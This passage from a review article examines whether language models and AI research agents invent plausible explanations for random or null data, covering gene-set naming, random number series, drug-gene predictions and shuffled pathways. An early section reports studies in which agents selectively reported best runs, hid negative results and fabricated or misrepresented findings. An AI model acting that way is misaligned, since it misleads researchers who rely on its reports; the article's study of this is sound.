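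Each agent found what it had been told to find. The first reported that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006), and the second found no significant association (p = 0.855). These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% confidence interval, on the same scale, runs from −0.050 to +0.060 and includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was less precise and did not show that the association is absent. Still, a reader who saw only one report would probably misjudge how settled the question is.

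E-values allow an agent to keep running new tests, but only if every result goes into the combined e-value. Suppose an agent tries five independent analyses in each round and reports only the smallest p-value. With κ at 0.5 and a true null hypothesis, the average e-value per round would be about 2 instead of 1, and the combined e-value would average about 35 after five rounds, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

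Huang and colleagues saw no sign of this kind of selection in POPPER's 128 failures, although they relied mostly on another model to classify them. However, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no disclosure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports concealed negative results and circular validation. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tried to provoke misconduct by putting agents under pressure to complete their tasks, and 34.2% of 231 runs involved fabricated or misrepresented results. Because of that pressure, the figure is not a rate for ordinary use.

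Outsiders often can't tell how many attempts a research system made. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems, most of them built on language models. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

### Right results with wrong mechanisms

*Beyond fabrication* also mentions, in a single clause about someone else's study, that agents "may defend mechanisms that their own data contradict". In their own study, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked numbers in papers written by agents and found that about four in five unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. This would be a serious problem for a system like POPPER, because a genuine p-value from the wrong test looks just like one from the right test. Newer models may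 do better. When an AI judge checked whether numbers were traceable, it found fault in 58% of checks for Claude Opus 5, 14% for Opus 5.5 and none for GPT-6 Astra.

In *Position*, Eulig (2026) asked agents to distinguish muons from electrons in a physics simulation, using the times at which light from the particles reached a detector buried in ice. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with Gemini 2.5 models, the agent's result held up on the data it presented, but its explanation did not.

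Three of the Claude agents made the same mistake. At 10 metres, they found that a larger share of the light from electrons arrived early, and they attributed this to a sharper first burst. But they had defined "early" as the first 20% to 25% of each event's duration. Electron events had about eight times as much light as muon events, including a few late arrivals that stretched their duration, so most of their light counted as early. When Eulig counted only light from the first nanosecond, the share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. At 25 metres, the agents' measure showed no difference between the two particles.

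Eulig coded the runs alone and covered only one physics problem, so the study shows that this failure happens but not how common it is. It also shows a weakness in the third view, because a test can confirm a result that several different mechanisms would predict. For example, POPPER could validate the claim that a gene regulates IL-2 without validating an explanation of how the gene does so.

Eulig suggests using the mechanism to predict results under conditions that the agent did not use to support it, then checking that prediction against data. This caught four of the seven cases, and recalculating with the better measure caught the other three, though Eulig designed both checks after seeing the errors. A wrong mechanism can still pass if it happens to predict correctly in every condition tested.

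### Data and interpretation in Kosmos

An evaluation of Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, suggests how much harder interpretation is than analysis. Kosmos works on a dataset for up to 12 hours, and in an average run it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. They reproduced 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirmed 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of the statements that interpreted the two together were accurate.

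Mechanism stories mostly belong in that last group. The percentages imply that the group contained only 19 statements, 11 of them accurate, so the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developers also selected the three reports. But the gap is in the direction one would expect if running an analysis is easier than explaining it.

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested hypotheses from Kosmos about radiation against randomly chosen genes. One was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. The idea is biologically sensible, but the correlation was weak and in the opposite direction, and 75.6% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. The paper calls the hypothesis refuted, which is too strong a conclusion from only four cell lines.

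A set of 12 genes for predicting the return of prostate cancer gave mixed results. The clearest success was the gene CDO1. In Nusrat and Nusrat's test, its activity predicted part of the response to radiation in breast cancer cells better than all but about 39 of 10,000 random genes. But the test used the same data as Kosmos. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching through thousands of genes, a result this good would not be surprising, and only new data could rule out chance.

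### The call for adversarial experiments

Fa and Culjak argue that this need for new data separates science from programming. When an agent writes software, it can run the program and discard versions that fail. When it reanalyses a fixed dataset, it mostly finds more ways to tell a plausible story. They want researchers to treat agents' claims as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them, and to publish each claim with the best available attempt to refute it. They say there is little excuse for omitting that attempt now that agents have made analysis easy.

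They regard POPPER as evidence that agents can do this kind of work, but object that the current version only analyses existing databases. They cite the RAB39A error as an example of what can go wrong. Huang and colleagues designed POPPER to accept p-values from laboratory experiments as well, but had not tried this.

A reanalysis can still expose many weak claims with little effort, and laboratories will need some way to decide which hypotheses deserve an experiment. Fa and Culjak expect the problem to shrink as agents gain control of automated laboratories. Even then, someone has to choose an experiment that could prove the proposed mechanism wrong. Repairing a gene in deaf mice can show whether the gene causes the deafness, but a mechanism that also includes a protein, a cell type and a chain of events needs a test for each.

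## Do the systems decline to explain random genes and random numbers?

If models can recognise real associations, they should decline to explain a random list of genes, or at least report much lower confidence than they do for a real list. Models that can produce a mechanism for anything should explain both about as readily. Researchers have tested this with two versions of the same gene-set tool, and the results seem to conflict. GPT-4 declined to name most random lists, while GPT-4o proposed functions for nearly all of them, with almost as much confidence as it reported for real lists.

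### GPT-4 on random and half-random lists

Hu and colleagues took 100 gene sets from the Gene Ontology and made two altered versions of each, one with half of its genes random and one with all of them random. They gave every version to five models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro, Mistral AI's Mixtral Instruct and Meta's Llama 2. All five received the same prompt, which let them decline by reporting a confidence of zero.

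GPT-4 gave zero confidence to 87% of the fully random sets and at least medium confidence to 96% of the real ones. If a convincing story is one with at least medium confidence, the hit rate is 96% and the false-alarm rate is no more than 13%, so the likelihood ratio is at least 7.4. (With only 100 random sets, the 13% could easily be 8% or 21% in a larger sample.)

A refusal was even more informative than a name. GPT-4 declined at most 4% of the real sets, so if one set in ten were real, a refusal would lower the chance that a given set was real from 10% to about 0.5%.

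The other four models had the same option but were falsely confident about random sets. Three of them still reported significantly lower confidence for random sets than for real ones, but Llama 2 did not. In an illustrative example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4's confidence fell from 0.92 for the real set to 0.80 for the half-random version and zero for the random one, while Llama 2 reported 0.87 each time. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct named the real sets about as accurately as GPT-4, so testing only real sets would not have shown how differently they handle random ones.

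The half-random sets are harder to interpret because half of the genes share a function, and a name for that function would be correct. But the prompt included an instruction to base confidence partly on the proportion of genes involved, so the confidence score should still fall. It fell significantly for every model except Llama 2.

Hu and colleagues also ran conventional enrichment analysis on the same gene sets. This method looks for biological categories that are unusually common among the genes. It found the correct category for every real set, and at least one significant category for nearly every half-random set and 27% of the random sets. The rate for random sets was about twice GPT-4's false-alarm rate. They take the half-random result as a sign that enrichment analysis is less conservative than GPT-4, but a researcher with a noisy experiment might well want software that can detect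 a function shared by half of the genes.

Declining can also mean missing a real function. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 300 gene lists from laboratory experiments, it named a common function for 135 and declined the rest, while enrichment analysis found a significant category for 229. Enrichment analysis therefore labelled at least 94 lists that GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 may have missed real functions in some of these, but enrichment analysis would label about 81 of 300 lists even if all were random. Nobody knows which of the experimental lists have a common function, so this comparison can't show which method was right more often.

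Many of the labels from enrichment analysis also matched their lists loosely. When the researchers required an overlap of at least 20% between a list and the genes associated with its name, 21 of GPT-4's names qualified, compared with four from enrichment analysis.

### GPT-4o on contaminated lists

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, ran a larger test with a modified version of the same tool. They took 4,146 gene sets from the Gene Ontology and replaced their genes with random ones in steps of 5%, until none of the original genes remained. The paper appeared in July 2026 but used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. For each list, GPT-4o proposed up to five functions, each with a summary and a confidence score.

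The average confidence was 0.75 for the real sets and 0.69 for the fully random ones, and the scores clustered around a few values, such as 0.70 and 0.75. As a rough illustration, if the scores in each group were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.06 would give an AUROC of about 0.66, which is better than guessing. But a score of 0.70 would tell a researcher very little about whether a set was real.

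GPT-4o also rarely declined. Five functions for each of 4,146 lists would total 20,730, and GPT-4o returned between 20,548 and 20,671 at every level of contamination. It therefore refused outright for at most about 1% of the lists, even when every gene was random.

### Why the two results differ

The prompts differed in several ways. Hu and colleagues asked for a single name for the most prominent biological process, warned against generic names such as "Cellular Signaling and Regulation", and gave one worked example. GPT-4 declined to explain most of the random lists, even though the prompt wrongly described them, like every other list, as a "system of interacting proteins".

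Tan and colleagues used a slightly modified version of the updated prompt from Hu and colleagues' website. They do not say in their article whether their version kept the option to decline.

| | Hu and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | GPT-4o |
| Request | One name for the main process | Up to five functions |
| Explicit option to decline | Yes | Unclear |
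| Genes per list | 3 to 100 | 15 to 500 |
| Real lists | 96% at medium confidence or above | Average confidence of 0.75 |
| Random lists | 87% at zero confidence | Average confidence of 0.69 |

The simplest explanation is that the newer prompt may have left out the option to decline, which would have given GPT-4o little choice but to name something. If the prompt did include the option, GPT-4o almost never used it. The option can't fully explain how models behave, because GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2 all had it and were still falsely confident.

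Asking for five functions may also make random gene lists harder to tell from real gene sets. A random list of 100 genes will usually contain a few that act in the immune system and a few that help cells divide. Either group could justify one of five suggestions, even though neither would justify a name for the whole list. Averaging the scores of all five suggestions also brings the real sets closer to the random ones, because the fifth-best description of a real set deserves a lower score than the best one.

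However, GPT-4o did not always propose as many functions as it was allowed. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues asked for up to twenty functions for each of 50 lists of interacting proteins, and GPT-4o proposed 4.6 on average. A limit of five may just have been close to the number it would have proposed anyway.

The difference in models is a third possible explanation. GPT-4o is newer than the GPT-4 version that declined so often, but newer models are not necessarily more likely to decline. List length could also contribute, because a longer random list contains more genes that happen to be related.

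The two studies differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't separate the effects. Hu and colleagues gave all five models the same prompt, so their results do show that the model matters. But neither study tested one model on the same random lists with and without the option to decline, or asked it for one function and then for five. Hu and colleagues estimated a cost of about five cents per list for GPT-4, so running 100 random lists under all four combinations would have cost about $20.

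### Random numbers, with and without permission to decline

An experiment outside biology tested the same models with and without the option to decline. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, showed five models the first five numbers of a series and asked them to explain its regularity in one sentence. Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding 8 each time, and others were random. A second version of the prompt added that a model could call the series random if it found no significant regularity.

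The table gives the percentage of 100 random series that each model called random.

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt that allowed "random" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 28% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |
| Average | 12.8% | 75.8% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt changed the results greatly for four of the models and slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models did not get worse at recognising real patterns. Every model explained every arithmetic series correctly with both prompts, and average performance on the other simple series rose slightly.

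On average, the models proposed a rule for 87.2% of random series with the original prompt and 24.2% with the new one. Since the figure for arithmetic series was 100%, the likelihood ratio of a proposed rule rises from 1.15 to 4.1. With the original prompt, a proposed rule was almost no evidence that one existed.

The models did much worse when random numbers looked orderly. Ishikawa and colleagues also generated random series of increasing numbers, such as 17, 25, 33, 43, 50. Even when permitted to call a series random, the models did so for only 36.4% of these, which lowers the likelihood ratio to about 1.6. This is a bad sign for mechanism generators, because the false associations that researchers take seriously usually look sensible.

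Some of the proposed rules fit. For the series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 described two interleaved sequences, one falling by 27 and the other rising by 24. This matches all five numbers, although any five numbers will fit some formula. Other rules failed almost immediately. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing the digits of each number, then alternately adding and subtracting 29. That produces 74 from 54, but the next number should then be 18, not 24. The more elaborate suggestions from o3 and o4-mini involved atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

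Ishikawa and colleagues also used o3 to judge all the answers. With the original prompt, o3 accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers about random series, including the 28 that called the series random. The 48 it rejected were all rules it had proposed. The exact percentages depend on this judge, which Ishikawa and colleagues had checked on only 21 descriptions. In that check, it made one serious error, rejecting a description that they considered acceptable.

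### Testing the proposed functions

The rules that o3 rejected suggest that a separate check can catch bad explanations when a model does not decline to give them. Tan and colleagues developed such a check for gene sets. It measures how closely a proposed function matches what is known about the listed genes, without using the model's confidence.

The check starts with descriptions of more than 18,000 human genes. GPT-4o wrote each one by summarising up to 40 sentences from published papers. An embedding model then turned each description into a vector, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. It did the same for each proposed function, using the name and summary GPT-4o had written.

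The software compares the function's vector f with each gene's vector g by calculating their cosine similarity:

similarity = (f · g) / (|f| × |g|)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, and the denominator adjusts for the vectors' lengths. Texts with similar meanings should score higher.

A vague function may be highly similar to the descriptions of thousands of genes, so the software also checks whether the genes on the list tend to be more similar to the function than all the other genes are. It uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the rankings of two groups, and requires a p-value below 0.05.

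It also requires a minimum difference between the groups, a Cliff's delta of at least 0.147. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random gene from the list is more similar to the function than a random gene from outside it, minus the chance that it is less similar. Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.147 means that the listed gene is more similar about 57% of the time, which is not a demanding standard.

The results changed much more with contamination than the confidence scores did:

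| Share of random genes | Proposed functions that passed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 43.2% |
| 100% | 6.4% |

Passing the test has a likelihood ratio of 13 (83.2 divided by 6.4). If one in ten proposed functions came from a real gene set, a pass would raise the chance that a given function was one of them from 10% to about 59%.

Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a set of genes for "postsynaptic specialization organization", which concerns the receiving side of connections between nerve cells. For the real set, GPT-4o proposed five functions with confidence scores between 0.60 and 0.85. "Synapse Formation and Plasticity" scored 0.85 and passed easily, with a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰. "Gene Expression Regulation and Protein Modification", which could describe many genes, scored 0.60 and failed.

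With half of the genes replaced, GPT-4o still proposed two functions related to nerve cells, with scores of 0.75 and 0.85. Both passed, but their p-values were far weaker, at about 2 × 10⁻⁴. With all of the genes replaced, it again proposed five functions, with scores between 0.50 and 0.70, and none passed. The highest score in this example therefore fell from 0.85 to 0.70, so a researcher who looked only at the best suggestion might have learned more than the averages imply. However, the highest score was still 0.85 when half of the genes were random.

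The 6.4% false-alarm rate is for a single function, but a researcher receives five. If the five results were independent, at least one function would pass for 28% of random lists. They are probably not independent, since one model wrote all five from the same list, so the true figure may be lower. Keeping whichever function passes still raises the false-alarm rate above 6.4%, just as picking the best of several stories raises it.

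Tan and colleagues applied the method to 20 genes whose activity changed when researchers treated breast cancer cells with a compound called NECA. Enrichment analysis had found nothing significant. GPT-4o proposed five functions with confidence scores between 0.60 and 0.75, and three had p-values below 0.05: cell adhesion (0.00024), immune response (0.017) and growth signalling (0.024). A standard correction for five tests would lower the threshold to 0.01, which only cell adhesion would meet. Tan and colleagues point out that some genes related to cell adhesion also predict how strongly cancer cells respond to NECA. This supports the result, although they selected those genes from a longer list of predictors.

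The check may also work less well outside the Gene Ontology. In a related test, the three best embedding models matched over 93% of Gene Ontology gene sets to their correct descriptions. They matched about 80% of sets linked to diseases in genome-wide studies, but only 24% to 36% of sets from experiments with chemicals or altered genes. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of processes that such experiments set off. Failing the check is therefore weak evidence against a function proposed for a gene set from one of these experiments.

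The check measures whether the genes on a list have something in common, not whether the finding behind the list is real. Pavlidis and colleagues simulated scans for natural selection, and the false lists these scans returned often contained related genes. A model could pass the check by describing what those genes share, even though selection had not acted on any of them. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that similarity can't distinguish a gene that activates a process from one that suppresses it.

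### Treatments with no effect

The gene-set tests gave the models names but no data. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put the data in the prompt. They adapted a task psychologists use to study why people believe in useless remedies. Each of 1,000 scenarios listed 20 to 100 patients and recorded whether each one took a treatment and whether each one recovered. The recovery rate was the same with and without the treatment, for example 40% in both groups.

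The models rated how effective the treatment was from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 meaning "quite effective". The correct answer was 0.

| Model (2024) | Average rating | Ratings of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The ratings were, if anything, slightly higher for treatments that were unnamed or had invented names, such as the medicine "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn" disorder, than for real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever. Familiarity with the treatments therefore doesn't explain the ratings, although a model might reasonably rely on its general knowledge of a real drug over a few dozen records.

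The test has two important limits. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out the recovery rates and compare them. The test also included no scenarios in which the treatment worked, so the results give a false-alarm rate but no hit rate. A model that rated every useless treatment at 75 and every effective one at 95 would score badly here, even though it separated the two perfectly. Carro and colleagues also note that models may avoid the ends of a scale, which would count against them when the right answer is 0.

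In an earlier study, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers had these three models write news headlines for 100 research abstracts about spurious correlations, from a website that collects absurd ones. GPT-4o mini implied cause and effect in 35% of its headlines and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so least often, at a rate close to the 22% that other researchers had found in press releases written by people. A headline such as "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" is partly a joke, so these figures probably overstate how often the models would imply cause and effect in a serious explanation.

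In a second version of the task, the user wrongly assumed that the study in the abstract had found a cause. All three models then implied causation more often, and GPT-4o mini's rate rose the most. A user who asks why a gene causes a disease makes the same kind of assumption.

The two studies ranked the models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious with headlines, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the lowest ratings to useless treatments. A model's caution in one task therefore does not reliably predict its caution in another, and neither result can replace a test on genes.

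Newer models may reason better about causes. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, problems in which two independent causes could produce the same effect. If the effect has occurred and one cause is known to be present, the other cause becomes less likely. People tend to adjust for this too little, but most of the models adjusted more than people did. Asking the models to reason step by step also made many of them less sensitive to irrelevant text in the prompt. This suggests that the treatment test may have put its models at a disadvantage by having them answer with only a number.

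However, the problems presented both causes as real, so they did not test whether a model would reject a false one. Dettki and colleagues also found that most models relied more heavily than people on the causal links in the prompt and made less allowance for unmentioned causes. This would be a weakness in a mechanism generator, because an unmentioned cause is the correct explanation for a confounded association.

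## Does the explanation depend on the particular association or on familiar names?

A model could reject every random gene list without using any information about the particular association it has to explain. Some genes respond to almost any stress, and some appear in many disease studies. A model that has learned which genes these are can explain their associations confidently, and be right fairly often, without using the drug or disease named in the question.

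If models recognise real associations, their answers should change when the drug or disease changes, but if they can explain anything, a familiar name should be enough to produce a convincing story. Experiments on cells are a good way to test this, because researchers can measure whether a drug changed a gene's activity. A drug paired with a gene whose activity it did not change is a null input that still looks sensible, unlike a list of random genes.

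### A mechanism for a drug that did nothing

*Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models whether particular drugs change the activity of particular genes in C32, a human melanoma cell line. The test had 74,642 drug–gene pairs from 265 drugs and 2,000 genes. In 29.0% of the pairs, the drug had a statistically significant effect above a minimum size. The rest showed little sign of any effect, though a few may have had weak effects that the experiment missed.

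The standard prompt came from an earlier system, VCWorld. The prompt described the drug, the gene and the cells, listed results for other drugs, and asked for a step-by-step mechanism followed by a verdict of yes, no or insufficient evidence. One step told the model to "focus primarily on constructing the positive mechanism".

One pair was gemfibrozil, a drug that lowers blood fats, and GADD45B, a gene involved in the response to stress. The drug had no measured effect on the gene, but Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B answered that it did. In its explanation, gemfibrozil activates a receptor called PPARalpha, which makes cells burn more fat. Burning fat produces reactive oxygen molecules, which switch on two stress pathways that raise the activity of GADD45B. The model also cited oleic acid, a fatty acid that acts on the same receptor and had changed the gene's activity in these cells. The explanation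 is specific and mostly reasonable biology, and a reader could not tell from its wording that the effect did not occur.

Mistral-7B said yes to 92.1% of the queries it answered. The hit and false-alarm rates below are derived from Yuan and colleagues' accuracy and F-scores, after reversing an adjustment that lowered each model's scores for unanswered queries. The first three models date from 2023 to early 2025 and the last three from 2026.

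| Model, standard prompt | Answered yes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92.1% | 90% | 93% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.2% | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 54.2% | 58% | 53% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 29.3% | 75% | 8.6% | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.8% | 77% | 5.3% | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.3% | 51% | 2.3% | 22 |

A yes from the three older models was almost no evidence of an effect. The three newer models seem to perform very well, and GPT-5.4 mini even gave a yes too rarely. But most of this success seems to come from information about the gene, and little from information about the drug.

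### A baseline that ignores the drug

Yuan and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule. For each gene, the score for every new drug is the share of up to 50 other drugs with known results that changed the gene. GADD45B had responded to 4 of 11 drugs, so its score is 0.36 for gemfibrozil and every other new drug.

With all the pairs pooled, this rule had an AUROC of 0.990. The best language model with the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-9B, reached about 0.86 after the same correction for unanswered queries. The rule does so well because some genes in this test respond to nearly every drug and others to almost none, so the gene's name is almost enough to predict the answer.

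In an invented example of the effect, gene A responds to nine of ten drugs and gene B to one. A generator produces a convincing explanation for every question about gene A and for none about gene B.

| | Real effects with a convincing story | Null pairs with a convincing story | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 9 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Gene B | 0 of 1 | 0 of 9 | – |
| Both together | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 |

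The pooled likelihood ratio is 9, although the generator ignores the drug. The pooled AUROC is also high, at 0.90. Comparing each of the ten real effects with each of the ten null pairs gives 100 comparisons, of which the generator ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly. The other 18 are ties, which count as half. Within either gene, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The pooled figure has some meaning, because someone who knew nothing about the two genes would learn from the stories that gene A's associations are usually real. The stories would add nothing for someone who already knew this, or for a researcher trying to find out which drugs affect gene A.

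Systems that do not use language have the same problem. Yuan and colleagues tested STATE and PerturbDiff, two specialised models of how cells respond to treatment. Both had a pooled AUROC of about 0.99 on these data but scored close to 0.5 within genes. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) compares eight methods and baselines on six datasets in which researchers altered single genes, and finds that a simple average of the training data remained competitive. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses a similar baseline, which predicts the same average response to every treatment. A model has to beat this baseline to show that it has learned something about the particular treatment.

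### Scoring within each gene

Yuan and colleagues therefore also scored each gene separately. They calculated how often a drug that changed the gene ranked above a drug that did not, then averaged the results over all genes with both kinds of drug. The rule that ignores the drug scores exactly 0.5 on this measure.

With the standard prompt, the six language models had reported scores between 0.39 and 0.49. These are below chance mostly because they are adjusted for unanswered queries. Without the adjustment, the scores range from about 0.50 to 0.55, and GPT-5.4 mini has the highest. So a model whose "yes" answers had a pooled likelihood ratio of about 22 was barely better than chance at telling which drugs affected a given gene.

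The models may have inferred the genes' general tendencies from the prompts. The gemfibrozil prompt listed ten other drugs, four of which had changed GADD45B, so a model could estimate how responsive the gene was without knowing any pharmacology.

The low scores may partly reflect the answer format and the difficulty of the task. The models gave yes-or-no answers, which produce many ties within a gene and pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so the scores may somewhat understate the models' ability. Even a method that used measured results for related drugs reached only 0.574 with the same data and 0.627 with all the available data. Nobody knows how high a perfect method would score, because the measurements are noisy.

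### Showing the model related drugs

Yuan and colleagues blame the way the standard prompt presents evidence. It encourages the model to ask whether a link is plausible, but not to compare the drug with similar drugs that did and did not affect the same gene. Their remedy, CORE, makes this comparison explicit. It uses a knowledge graph, a network of recorded links between drugs, genes, diseases and so on, to find drugs related to the one in question. It then sorts them by whether they changed the gene, gives closer relatives more weight, and calculates

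score = V⁺ / (V⁺ + V⁻)

where V⁺ is the total weight of the related drugs that changed the gene and V⁻ is the total weight of those that did not. For gemfibrozil and GADD45B, oleic acid contributed 0.382 to V⁺. V⁻ was 3.346 and included the HIV drug ritonavir and the blood thinner clopidogrel. The score was therefore 0.10, and averaging it with a second score, based on genes that respond in similar ways, gave 0.095.

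When Qwen3.5-9B received this evidence, it answered no, with a probability of 0.095. It also wrote that the prompt's context contained no direct mechanistic link between PPARalpha and GADD45B, although it had described such a link in detail when given the standard prompt. The answer was now correct, but the explanation seems to have followed from the score, so it is hard to treat either explanation as independent evidence.

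CORE greatly reduced the bias towards yes. Mistral-7B's share of yes answers fell from 92.1% to 26.1%, and pooled scores improved for every model. The improvement within genes was much smaller:

| Method, C32 cells | Within-gene AUROC, as reported | Corrected for unanswered queries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, standard prompt | 0.465 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5 9B with CORE | 0.545 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, standard prompt | 0.492 | 0.55 |
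| GPT-5.4 mini with CORE | 0.556 | 0.56 |
| CORE's score alone, no language model | 0.574 | 0.57 |

Much of the reported gain came from the models answering more queries. They also did no better than CORE's own score. The prompt included that score as a default, with an instruction to keep its ordering unless there was a clear reason to change it.

Departing from the default score could lead to errors. For the drug elimusertib hydrochloride and the gene LINC00824, the default score was 0.41. The knowledge graph did not contain the drug, so the software substituted drugs with similarly spelled names, including crizotinib hydrochloride. Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered yes with a probability of 1.0.

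CORE helped more in four other cell lines, where researchers had reduced the activity of individual genes instead of adding drugs. Its score alone averaged 0.703 within genes across these lines. In the leukaemia line K562, correction raised Qwen3.5-9B from about 0.51 to 0.63, still well below the 0.711 for CORE's score alone. The knowledge graph covered nearly all the genes in the K562 test but only 27% of those in the C32 test, which may explain part of the difference.

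Language models might be more useful for choosing comparisons than for judging them. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes training a model by trial and error to pick genes related to the one researchers had altered. A simple program then predicted the response from the measured effects of altering those related genes. The model's choices were better than those from a knowledge graph, although the method needs measurements from the same cell line. This favours using a model to suggest comparisons, then judging them with data.

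### Shuffling the path between an enzyme and a disease

Researchers can also test what an explanation depends on by keeping the names and changing the evidence. Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026) did this in *HypoKG* with 550 chains of biochemical links taken from three standard databases. Each chain leads from an enzyme or related gene to a rare disease. Their literature search classed the connection between the two ends as novel for 94.5% of the chains.

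Six models wrote a hypothesis for each chain from each of four prompts. One prompt named only the enzyme, one named the enzyme and the disease, and two included the whole path. Given only the enzyme, the models most often wrote about fatty liver disease, Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes. These answers show how readily the models turned to familiar diseases, though none was an error, because the prompt didn't specify a disease.

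AI judges scored each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on five criteria. GPT-4o judged every model's work except its own, which Qwen3-235B judged. Hypotheses based only on the names of the enzyme and disease had the highest average total, 16.68 out of 25. Those from the two prompts with the full path averaged 15.14 and 14.96, perhaps because the extra evidence limited what the models could invent.

The full path helped on only one criterion, how well the strength of the claims matched the evidence. The two prompts that included it averaged 2.81 and 2.78, and names alone averaged 2.58. The judges' instructions may have created some of this lead, because they capped the score when a model confidently stated an unsupported link without seeing the path. However, three human experts who did not know which prompt had produced each hypothesis found a larger difference on a sample of 55 paths. Their scores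 averaged 3.48 and 3.18 with the full path and 2.11 with names alone.

Okonkwo and colleagues then shuffled the intermediate steps of 518 paths, leaving the enzyme and the disease in place, and had the models write new hypotheses. The table shows the AI judges' ratings for the first of the two full-path prompts, averaged over every model except GPT-4o.

| Rating | Original path | Shuffled path |
|---|---|---|
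| Claims match the evidence (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.01 |
| Novelty (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.78 |
| Total (5 to 25) | 14.89 | 13.60 |

Ratings for match with the evidence fell by 1.11 points for Qwen3-235B, 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.70 for GPT-4o. The rating for BioMistral-7B, a small biomedical model, fell by only 0.20, but it started at 1.94 and so had little room to fall. With the second prompt, BioMistral-7B's rating hardly changed.

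Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that the stronger models were using the order of the steps. This is probably at least partly right, but the ratings alone can't establish it. The judges saw a path alongside each hypothesis, but the paper doesn't specify whether it was the original or the shuffled one. If it was the shuffled one, even a hypothesis that ignored the path could have looked less well supported, because a scrambled path supports very little. The human experts rated only hypotheses from unshuffled paths, so their ratings can't resolve this.

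Even with shuffled paths, the models still wrote hypotheses that looked good in other respects. Novelty stayed the same, and the total score fell by only 1.3 points out of 25, a difference that a reader judging by general impression could easily miss. The experiment cannot provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, because nobody knows which of the 550 paths join an enzyme to a disease it really affects.

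### Causal claims and gene-knockdown experiments

Relying on familiar links would do little harm if published links were a good guide to what happens in cells. Newsham, Kovačević and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology*, checked this with data from experiments that turned down one gene at a time and measured the others. They chose the 100 genes in the data that cancer papers mentioned most often. For each of the 9,900 ordered pairs, they asked Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, for the probability that the first gene affects the second.

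With only the names, the AUROC was 0.587. Adding the cancer type and measurement type raised it to 0.625, the best result. STRING, a large database of links between proteins, scored 0.460, though it isn't designed to show cause and effect.

Adding published passages about the two genes nearly always made the model's predictions worse. Newsham and colleagues found that gene pairs with published links were not significantly more likely to show a real effect in the experiments (p = 0.21), which is a likely reason. The published links may still be correct in other cell types. All 100 genes were well known, so the test can't show how the model would treat an obscure one.

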